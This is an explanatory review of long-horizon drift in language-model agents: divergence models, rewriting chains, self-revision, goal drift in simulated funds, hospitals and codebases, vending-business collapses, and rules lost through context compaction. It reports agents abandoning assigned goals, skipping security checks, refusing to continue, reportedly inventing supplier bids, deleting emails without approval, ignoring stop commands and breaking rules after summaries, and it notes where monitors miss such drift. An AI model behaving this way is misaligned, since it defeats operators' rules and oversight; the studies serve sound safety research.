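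D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) · ln(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

Here q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives continuation y at turn t, and p_t(y) is the reference model's probability. If the two models give every continuation the same probability, D is zero. If the tested model gives two words a 50% chance each and the reference model gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51.

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

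D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The function g describes how the divergence systematically tends to rise or fall from its present level, η_t is random variation, and δ_t is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. If g is positive at low levels and negative at high ones, it pulls D towards a resting point D*, where the expected change is zero.

To estimate that point, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

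D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

The line predicts no change at the resting point, D* = −a/b. In the main test, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points of 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, so the resting point is 20.4. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, the estimate fell to 17.6. In a second test, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Two reminders of the customer's goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%, and a model acting as judge gave scores about half a point or more higher on a five-point scale.

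The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is weaker evidence for a resting point than it appears. On a fitted line, the distance from D* changes from one turn to the next by a factor of 1 + b:

D_{t+1} − D* = (1 + b)(D_t − D*)

The distance shrinks only if b lies between −2 and 0. With reminders, the fitted b for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −2.44, so each step would multiply the deviation from 17.6 by 1 + b, or −1.44. The deviation would change sign and grow by 44% each time, and the divergence would swing ever more widely around 17.6 instead of settling there.

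A slope near −1 can also appear without any force that pulls the model back. If D_t were a series of unrelated random values around a fixed average, the next value would not depend on the present one, and the line would have a slope of exactly −1. The slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, so random variation of this kind could explain them. Short series also tend to produce negative slopes, even when nothing pulls the values toward an average. The rewriting test had eight turns, and so seven changes, and the rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are consistent with only seven points per fit.

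Reminders did not always lower the estimate either. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should have stayed close to zero, and one passage reports it as below 0.05, but the fitted resting point was 1.8.

There is a difficulty in the theory as well. The paper gives a limit on the distance from the resting point, which can be written as

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t · |D_0 − D*| + (m − d) / (1 − λ)

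where λ is between 0 and 1, m is the largest possible effect of chance and d is the average effect of the reminders. After many turns the first term on the right almost disappears. If the reminders are strong enough for d to exceed m, the right side becomes negative, which is impossible for a limit on a distance. The formula can be read only loosely, as a statement that chance keeps a system away from its resting point and reminders push the divergence down.

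Measuring drift as divergence from another model also limits the result. Both models read the same conversation, so if it pulls them in the same direction, the divergence between them stays flat. A high but steady divergence may reflect only a different way of writing. Dongre and colleagues found that a few small models did not move steadily away from GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns, and that reminders usually brought them closer. Ten turns are too few to show what would happen over hundreds.

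### Text that models rewrite many times

A rewriting chain is a simpler loop, because each round receives only the text from the round before. If the model always chooses the most likely output, the same text always produces the same rewrite. The number of texts below any given length is finite, so the chain must eventually return to an earlier text, and from then on it repeats itself. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such chains typically end in a fixed text or a short cycle.

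Experiments show how quickly a loop can settle. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), a model repeatedly revised abstracts at temperature zero, and every abstract stopped changing, after 2.6 rounds on average. The study also describes a looser kind of settling, in which later revisions change the wording slightly but stay within the same region. Not every chain settles, however, and the Markovian study finds that repeated processing can also move texts further apart.

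A chain that settles may already have lost some of the original meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed information through a series of translations and found that longer chains introduced more distortion. Adjusting the temperature and giving the model stricter instructions reduced the distortion but did not prevent it. Once the text stops changing, a monitor that compares each version only with the previous one will not detect the loss, so it has to keep the original for comparison.

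Different starting texts can also end up alike. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of a text as it passed from one model to the next. These properties moved towards attractors, states that a process approaches from many starting points. This effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. A tendency too small to notice in one output can become visible after many rounds because each round applies it again.

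Randomness doesn't necessarily prevent a loop from settling. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models turned text into an image, described the image in words, and used the description to make the next image. Across 700 runs at seven temperature settings, the images converged on 12 dominant motifs.

### Models that talk to themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each reads the other's output as if it came from a user, and nobody supplies a task or a fact from outside. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025, describes how two copies given little direction usually turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then began expressing gratitude and discussing spiritual themes.

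This resembles the attractors in rewriting chains. If a model tends to answer a warm message a little more warmly, two copies talking to each other will grow warmer until something limits them. A human user would often change the subject or ask for something practical. The recurring themes therefore show what the model drifts toward when nobody interrupts it, which may differ from how it behaves with users. They also don't show that the model has the experiences it describes.

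### Models that revise their own work

Many systems prompt a model to criticise a draft and improve it, sometimes for several rounds. This helps only if the model can detect the draft's faults and then avoid them.

In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models repeatedly refined their reasoning without any outside information. The meaning changed less and less from round to round, although the models kept changing words, sentences and organisation. Someone watching only the wording would have thought that revision was still making progress. Wrong answers persisted too, so the smaller changes in meaning didn't show that the models were converging on correct answers. *The Mirror Loop* also checked that the effect didn't come from shorter answers, and a manual review of a tenth of the sequences confirmed that the models were rephrasing their work.

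Revision can also make answers worse. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems and then use each solution as the draft for the next attempt, and accuracy declined over the rounds. When the model instead made independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy improved steadily. The main difference was whether the model's input included its earlier work.

A model that checks its own draft still has the draft in its context, so the draft may mislead it even after it correctly judges the draft to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at runs in which a model had correctly judged a supplied solution to be wrong. In those runs, the two Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a supplied solution, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy. Selecting these runs also favours good results, because a model that finds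 the error is more likely to understand the problem.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to check the running total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. A model's assessment of its own work is useful only to the extent that its judgement is more reliable than the work, and here it often was not.

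### When a loop settles on the right answer

Outside correction is the most direct remedy. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time and write a running count of the records. Without interference, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and the error neither grew nor disappeared, so the loop was stable but the count stayed wrong. When every later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

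A harder test placed irrelevant text before each message. The count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Adding the true count before every message reduced this to zero, but with neutral text of the same length, 19 runs had errors. The correct information seems to have prevented the errors, although the reminder's wording may have contributed.

A single reminder was less dependable. Serval gave it just after the first counting error in each of 15 runs. The count then stayed correct until the end in four runs, recovered for a time but failed again in four, and never recovered in five. In one run it recovered only briefly, and another run ended too soon to tell.

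The content of a reminder also matters. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every step instead of giving the true count, six of eight runs miscounted, and all eight soon made errors in recognising duplicate records. Restating the goal therefore may not always help, even though Dongre's results might suggest that it does. The experiments used one small model without reasoning. The true count came from a program that kept its own tally, so the method works only where such an outside record exists. For instance, a purchasing assistant's software could keep the month's total spending and supply it before each order.

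Reducing the model's dependence on its past errors also helps. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns they included, the longer it kept the running total correct. The simple error model above does not predict this, because a short history contains on average the same share of mistakes as a long one. The number of mistakes in the context, or the context's length, probably matters too. Removing history is safe in this task because each total depends only on the previous total and the new number. In tasks that need older material, deleting or summarising it causes other losses.

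Training can also reduce the dependence. Nam and colleagues trained small models with reinforcement learning, putting wrong answers into the context and rewarding the models for answering correctly anyway. Compared with the same training without wrong answers, this raised accuracy by 43% when the context contained the assistant's earlier mistakes and by 60% when it contained a user's mistake. The models became better at ignoring errors inserted by someone else, but not reliably better at correcting their own over successive attempts.

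The remaining condition is fresh information. Ordinary questions from the user brought the jailbroken Qwen broker back to normal replies. A failed program test or a new price from a supplier can interrupt a loop in a similar way, because its content doesn't depend on what the model predicted. Adding more text is not enough, as Serval's irrelevant passages show. Some tool results also add nothing new. An agent that rereads a file it wrote gets only its own work, and a trading agent's record of its past purchases can draw it away from its assigned goal.

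## How agents take over goals from their own history

An agent's record of its own actions can mislead it about its purpose as well as about facts. Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions move away from the objective in its system prompt. It can be hard to notice because each action may look like a sensible continuation of the one before. Much of the evidence comes from simulated businesses, where a program can check which objective each decision served.

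### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put an agent in charge of a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received a budget, news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it could look up each company's emissions. The fast-growing companies were heavy emitters and the low-emission ones grew slowly, so no purchase served both goals.

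The pressure came through the user's messages. An agent with the emissions goal read about competitors' higher returns and received emails from clients, such as a pension fund that needed 7% a year to pay its retirees. No message told the agent to change its goal, but once it began to drift, news articles praised the fund's new direction. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 20 times in each condition, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

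A later study of the same simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, uses a simple score for drift:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 · (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

B_system is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_misaligned is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and B_total is the whole budget. A GD score of 0 means the agent follows its assigned goal completely, and 1 means it has abandoned that goal. If the agent has 70 of its 100 million in the right stocks and 30 in the wrong ones, GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks. If the total includes idle cash, however, an agent with 40 million in the right stocks and 60 million in cash also scores 0.3. A monitor therefore needs the amounts as well as the score to distinguish an agent that is drifting toward the other goal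 from one that is hesitating to invest.

Arike and colleagues instead compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier holdings. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score for purchases was 0.2. A second score measured its failure to sell stocks that no longer suited its goal.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, purchase scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other consideration, significantly reduced drift in all four models.

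The stronger prompt worked less well when the agent had to switch goals. In these runs, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion in assets, then pursue its final goal of minimising emissions. The first phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers then measured drift over ten more. Longer first phases led to more drift. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of its 240 runs. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

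### Distance or imitation?

After a long first phase, the system prompt is far back in the context, which also contains many examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. Arike and colleagues edited the history to find out which mattered more.

The researchers first replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length, made up of a single repeated token. Drift was much lower for almost every measure and model, so distance from the system prompt doesn't explain most of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool exchanges with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless replies, and the models most prone to drift in the original test tended to be the most affected. The researchers attribute this to pattern-matching, the agent's tendency to respond as it has before.

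Most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The test also measures a crude kind of imitation. An agent that copies random strings calls no tools and buys nothing, so it gets a high drift score without adopting another goal. The result supports the idea that agents copy the form of their earlier replies, but it doesn't show that they also copy the purpose.

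A third experiment addressed that question more directly by swapping two models' histories. GPT-4o-mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude made some purchases against its goal when it continued GPT-4o-mini's history, which it had never done after its own. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

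If agents take over goals by imitating their own past actions, imitation can also keep an agent pursuing its assigned goal. An agent that buys the right stocks in the first few quarters can resist pressure by continuing to buy them. When its goal changes, the same habit leads it to buy the wrong stocks.

### Drift inherited from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues returned to the simulation with models from 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two with and without a separate reasoning stage and included the older GPT-4o-mini for comparison. In each of ten runs per model, an agent told to maximise profit managed the fund for 30 steps under pressure to cut emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

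The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The earlier agent's actions appeared in the newer model's context as if they were its own, and the goal in the system prompt was still profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to that goal when they started with a clean history, but now they adopted the earlier agent's drift and generally drifted further. In one run, Qwen described a renewable-energy company as a pivotal investment that reinforced the fund's commitment to sustainability.

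With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the system prompt. Results for most other models varied considerably between runs, even though every run began with the same history.

A model that passes a test with a clean history may therefore fail when it starts from one that already contains drift. This matters when an operator replaces a weak model with a stronger one partway through a task, since the new model receives the old one's record. Tests for that situation should include histories with drift. A monitor that looks only for sudden changes in behaviour could miss the problem, because the new model carries on as the old one did. Comparing each purchase with the system prompt would reveal the drift.

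### Goals that change midway

In the goal-switching test, Menon and colleagues reversed the order of the goals. The agent had to reduce emissions below a threshold and then, without a reminder, start maximising profit. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, the newer models consistently recognised when the second phase began. Most then showed little drift, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble following the new goal after a 32-step first phase.

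The takeover version was harder. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over for the next ten. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently brought drift down to zero after a 16-step first phase, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-step one.

Most of the models that failed had identified the right goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. In a run without a takeover, Qwen called two such holdings prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

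Old holdings can dominate the score. Suppose the fund receives the same budget every quarter and prices never change. If an agent buys low-emission stocks for 42 quarters and profitable ones for the next ten, but never sells anything, its final score is 42/52, or about 0.81. Its last ten purchases would score zero on their own. A monitor that examines only new actions would classify this agent as recovered, although most of the fund would still be in stocks bought for the old goal.

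Asking the agent about its goal would not reliably reveal the problem either. Arike and colleagues found that the goals their models stated at the end of a run generally matched their behaviour, but the newer models often stated the right goal while leaving most of the portfolio unchanged.

The goal-reversal test used each model's own history. A model maximised profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to tell the model to minimise emissions, and left the rest of the context unchanged. The model continued for ten steps with a history that contradicted its instructions. An operator who edits a system prompt during a long session creates much the same situation.

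The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate. Menon and colleagues had suspected that models might follow their own histories more readily than those of other models. The test can't show whether they do, because no model continued another model's history under the same conditions.

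Reasoning made a large difference to Claude in the reversal test, but not when Claude took over after a goal switch. In that second test, reasoning helped Gemini when the first phase was short, but not enough when it was long. GPT-5.1 was the steadiest model overall. It ignored another agent's drift but still accepted a new goal from the system prompt. This combination is useful because an agent that never departs from its original goal could be hard to correct.

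### Obedience to the system prompt

A model that gives the system prompt priority over other text might resist drift. To test this, Menon and colleagues gave each model a system prompt that demanded profit, followed immediately by a user message that demanded low emissions, and applied no other pressure. They measured the share of ten runs in which the average drift from the system prompt's goal stayed below 0.2.

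The table compares the results with those of the earlier tests.

| Model | Kept the goal after a drifted history | Recovered fully after a 32-step goal switch and takeover | Adopted a reversed goal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes | In every run |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | Third-highest rate |
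| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Partly | No | Usually | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | No | No | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Partly | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |

Qwen obeyed the system prompt fairly well when it directly conflicted with the user, yet repeatedly adopted goals from its history. The Gemini models usually sided with the user in a direct conflict, but switched at once when the system prompt changed. Obedience in a direct conflict was therefore a poor predictor of resistance to drift. This may be because a direct conflict makes the model choose between two instructions it can see, while a drifted history contains no rival instruction, only actions that make the wrong goal look like the current one.

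The small number of runs limits these comparisons. A model that fails 26% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about 5% of the time. In the pressure test, every model took over from the same GPT-4o-mini history, so another history might have produced a different ranking. The experiments ended in early February 2026, and their newest model was GPT-5.1, so they do not show whether models released since then inherit drift in the same way.

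### When the prompt is unclear

Some behaviour that counts as drift may be a reasonable reading of an unclear prompt. A fund manager told only to maximise profit might conclude that angry clients and polluted groundwater threaten future profits, and so buy cleaner stocks. Arike and colleagues tried to prevent such readings by writing messages that conflicted with the assigned goal. But environmental complaints can still be relevant to profit, whereas pension returns aren't relevant to emissions. This may partly explain why agents with the profit goal drifted more, although the researchers could not tell whether the messages or the models' own preferences caused the difference.

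The simulation's instructions weaken this defence, because they told the agent to treat the analysts' forecasts as accurate and base its decisions on them. In one of the transcripts that Menon and colleagues published, GPT-4o-mini named the stock with the highest forecast growth, then bought a cleaner one because of the criticism the fund faced.

The wording of the prompt also affects the measurements. Arike and colleagues used the stronger prompt for all their baseline runs and compared these with runs that had both the weaker prompt and added pressure. Some of the high scores under the weaker prompt may therefore come from the wording rather than the pressure.

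The original strong prompt told the agent to use its whole quarterly budget for profit but did not make clear whether it should also sell existing investments. To test the effect of this ambiguity, Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover from GPT-4o-mini with and without a sentence requiring the agent to sell them. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal perfectly with the sentence, but not without it. With the sentence, most other models drifted about as much or slightly less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more.

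The objection therefore explains much of GPT-5-mini's apparent drift but little of the other models'. Before treating an action as drift, an operator can check whether the same prompt produces it without the earlier history. If it does, the prompt is a more likely cause than the history.

### A hospital queue and a codebase

Menon and colleagues also built a simulation of an emergency room, in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients' deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity put pressure on the agent to treat the most serious cases first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made. In a queue of two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, the agent can put four pairs in the wrong order. If one uninsured patient stands ahead of both insured ones and the other is last, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

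Most of the newer models again resisted the pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. The newer models recovered from a history of goal drift far better than in the trading simulation. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, and only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully after a goal switch.

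The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Old mistakes also disappear as patients leave the queue, whereas unsuitable stocks remain until the agent sells them. The comparison is rough because each condition had only five runs. A low drift score also doesn't necessarily mean the agent behaved well, since its assigned goal puts an insured patient with a minor complaint ahead of an uninsured one who may die.

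The direction of the pressure matters in programming too. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and a series of 12 tasks, with comments in the code opposing the rule (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*). In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in all ten runs. When the rule required the check and the comments favored speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift.

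The same model had resisted a drifted history in the trading simulation, so resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. The cause is less certain than in the takeover tests, because the agent's own earlier violations and hostile comments built up in its context at the same time. Some of the comments also looked like mandatory notices from the company's lawyers or security staff, which an agent might reasonably have taken as newer instructions.

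### Businesses misled by their own records

A false belief in an agent's history can be as disruptive as a false goal. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. It could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

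All the models had runs that collapsed, often starting with a small mistake about a delivery. An agent read the expected date in a supplier's email and assumed the goods had arrived that morning, though they came later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then failed. The agent often treated this failure as a crisis when it could have waited or checked again.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, which the agent took for theft and reported to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the business no longer existed. The business had closed only in the agent's own messages, but the agent interpreted every later event as if the closure were real.

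An o3-mini agent got stuck in a different way. It began writing that it would use a tool instead of calling it, and continued for about 1,300 messages. This resembles the copying of form in the random-string experiment, but nobody tested the cause by editing the agent's history.

Outside information sometimes helped an agent recover. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had declared its business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it looked again at a supplier's email. It noticed that the email was more recent than its failed attempt to restock, realised that the goods had arrived and began selling again.

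Backlund and Petersson found little sign that a full memory explained the collapses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. This is evidence against the history's length being the sole cause, but it doesn't show which part of the history was responsible.

These results are from early 2025, and the test has since become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers and delays. Claude Opus 5 set a record in the vending test in 2026 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Such dishonesty isn't goal drift if it serves the goal of making money, so a monitor that measures only departure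 from the goal would miss it.

Later models still sometimes repeat decisions that their own records show to be poor. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with three runs each. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. The order included products that had sold nothing in that period, and the agent bought 80 more units of one of them when the warehouse already held 2,158.

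A GLM-5.3-Flash agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. The simulation rejected the requests, and the agent corrected its plan. Five days later it made the same four requests and had to correct them again. The agents may have been copying their earlier actions or following a poor rule they had never revised. Shi and colleagues offer the cases as illustrations and make no claim about how common they are or what caused them.

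Notes that an agent writes to guide itself can add to the confusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". The model earned much less than earlier Opus models. However, Andon Labs suspects compaction contributed to the poor results. At the "Max" reasoning setting, the model filled its context faster, and the harness compacted its history more than twice as often as at the lower "High" setting, where the model performed much better.

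## What is lost when a long history is summarised

After compaction, the harness sends the model only a summary of the older history and whatever comes after that summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out. Many of these omissions are harmless. A purchasing assistant doesn't need last month's price lists, but it does need to know that an employee asked it to avoid a certain supplier, and that request may be one line in a history of 100,000 tokens. Andon Labs suspects that compaction hurt its vending agent.

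### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes summarisation on the company's own servers. When a request passes a token threshold, 150,000 by default, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. On later requests, the server drops every message that came before the summary. Other harnesses set the threshold as a share of the context window. *Compaction*, in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives a default of 90%. Anthropic also shows developers how to trigger a summary from their own code, for instance after a set number of support tickets.

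The model that does the work usually writes the summary too, although Docker recommends using a smaller model. Many harnesses keep the system prompt word for word, and some keep the latest messages. The summarising model and its instructions determine what is kept from the rest. By default, Anthropic instructs the model to write a summary for continuing the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules.

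A summary of an agent's progress tends to lose prohibitions. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that such a summary covers what the agent has done and what it should do next. A rule about what it must not do fits neither category, so the summary seems complete without it. In one of their simulations, an operator asked an agent to prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release, but not to carry it out. If a test of the rollback failed, the agent was to wait for the release owner. The summary correctly recorded that the goal was to recover the service, that the test had failed and that a direct rollback was available, but it left out the prohibition. The agent then changed the live system without permission. When the summary included the prohibition, the same model asked the release owner first.

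The summarising model also has to predict what the agent will need later. In the coding and web-browsing runs that Chen and colleagues examined for *Slipstream*, about 90% of the failures due to compaction were omissions. Distorted instructions, like the one for a coding agent to remove a function everywhere, were much rarer.

### A lost instruction in an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had tried to delete her emails without approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instructions to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the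 agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. The lost instruction doesn't explain this, since she presumably sent those commands after the compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before its context reached 100,000 tokens. The harness then compacted the history and sent a short message such as "continue", after which the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

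Two things determine such a figure: how often the summary loses the rule, and how often the agent then breaks it. With a bar meaning "given that",

P(violation) = P(lost) · P(violation | lost) + P(kept) · P(violation | kept)

Of the 75 sessions in which the summary left out the rule, 28 ended in a violation, compared with 2 of the 25 in which it kept the rule. The overall violation rate was therefore 0.75 × 28/75 + 0.25 × 2/25 = 0.30.

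The cause is still somewhat uncertain because the agent received the message "continue" only after compaction and may have taken it as permission. Sending the same message in sessions with the full history would have resolved this.

### The same request with and without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, made that comparison. (This is a different Chen from the one who led *Slipstream*.) Each of nine tasks began with a rule, continued with harmless work and ended with a request to break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen measured

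Δ = v(C(c), r) − v(c, r)

Here c is the full history, C(c) is the compacted version, r is the request and v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call, so the result did not depend on another model's judgement. Seven models did each task three times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule in the three most relevant conditions.

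| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Agents that never received the rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs, because many of the requests were ordinary and only the rule made them wrong. Agents that received the rule never did it before compaction but did it in 30% of runs afterwards, almost two-thirds of the rate without the rule. Two models did it more often after compaction than without the rule, and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But each figure for a single model comes from only 27 runs. DeepSeek did the forbidden thing in 16 runs after compaction and 10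 without the rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chen then sorted the runs of five models by whether the summary had kept the rule. The models violated the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these runs included hostile text in the history that was meant to influence the summary, which is another way a rule can be lost. A language model judged whether each rule had survived, but a simple keyword search on all seven models gave similar results, with violations in 1% of runs where the rule was kept and 43% where it was not.

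A test on GLM-5.1 gives firmer evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. The model also never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted history, so length alone, which can lower accuracy, did not cause the violations.

Five of the nine tasks used rules that a company might make for itself, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points. The other four tasks used general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse most requests that would break such norms, so they don't need a reminder in the context. A company that tested its agent after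 compaction only with dangerous requests would see little change, and could miss the loss of its own rules.

Chen's harness deliberately compacted the history heavily. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Agents with longer summaries should therefore lose fewer rules at each compaction, but they may still lose them over a long session, since violations rose from 0% to 78% over four successive rounds.

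### The writer of the summary and the place of the rule

GLM-5.1 had no violations after compaction in the main test. This could mean that it follows rules well or that it writes good summaries. To find out which, Chen had each of three models act on its own summaries and on those of the other two, using the five company rules and 15 runs per combination. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation.

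| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in about half the runs when it worked from another model's summary, so its good result came mostly from its own summaries. Averaged over the acting models, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, it ranged from 29% when Claude acted to 55% when DeepSeek did. A careful agent therefore helps, but a summary that keeps the rule helps more. These results only partly support Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarising model and not the acting one. GLM's advantage also depended on the harness. With the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available toolkit, it broke the rule in 70% of 20 runs.

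Where a rule enters the context also matters. Chen gave three models the same company rules in four ways. Compaction caused no rise in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry loaded from memory and 33 when it came in a tool result. The design nearly guaranteed the zero, because the summary never replaced the system message. Still, the results show which rules are at risk. A spending limit is safe from compaction if it is in a preserved system prompt, but not if an employee typed it or the agent read it in a policy document.

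A harness that kept the oldest turn along with the newest ones had no violations, because the rule was in the oldest turn. One that simply deleted the oldest messages did worst of the four methods tested, with a violation rate of 38%.

### Why benchmark scores hardly move

Earlier compaction does not always lower an agent's score on long tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks in which an agent works for hours to reproduce a research paper, rebuild a program or train a small model. They varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored much the same throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research-paper benchmark when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and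 about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or more.

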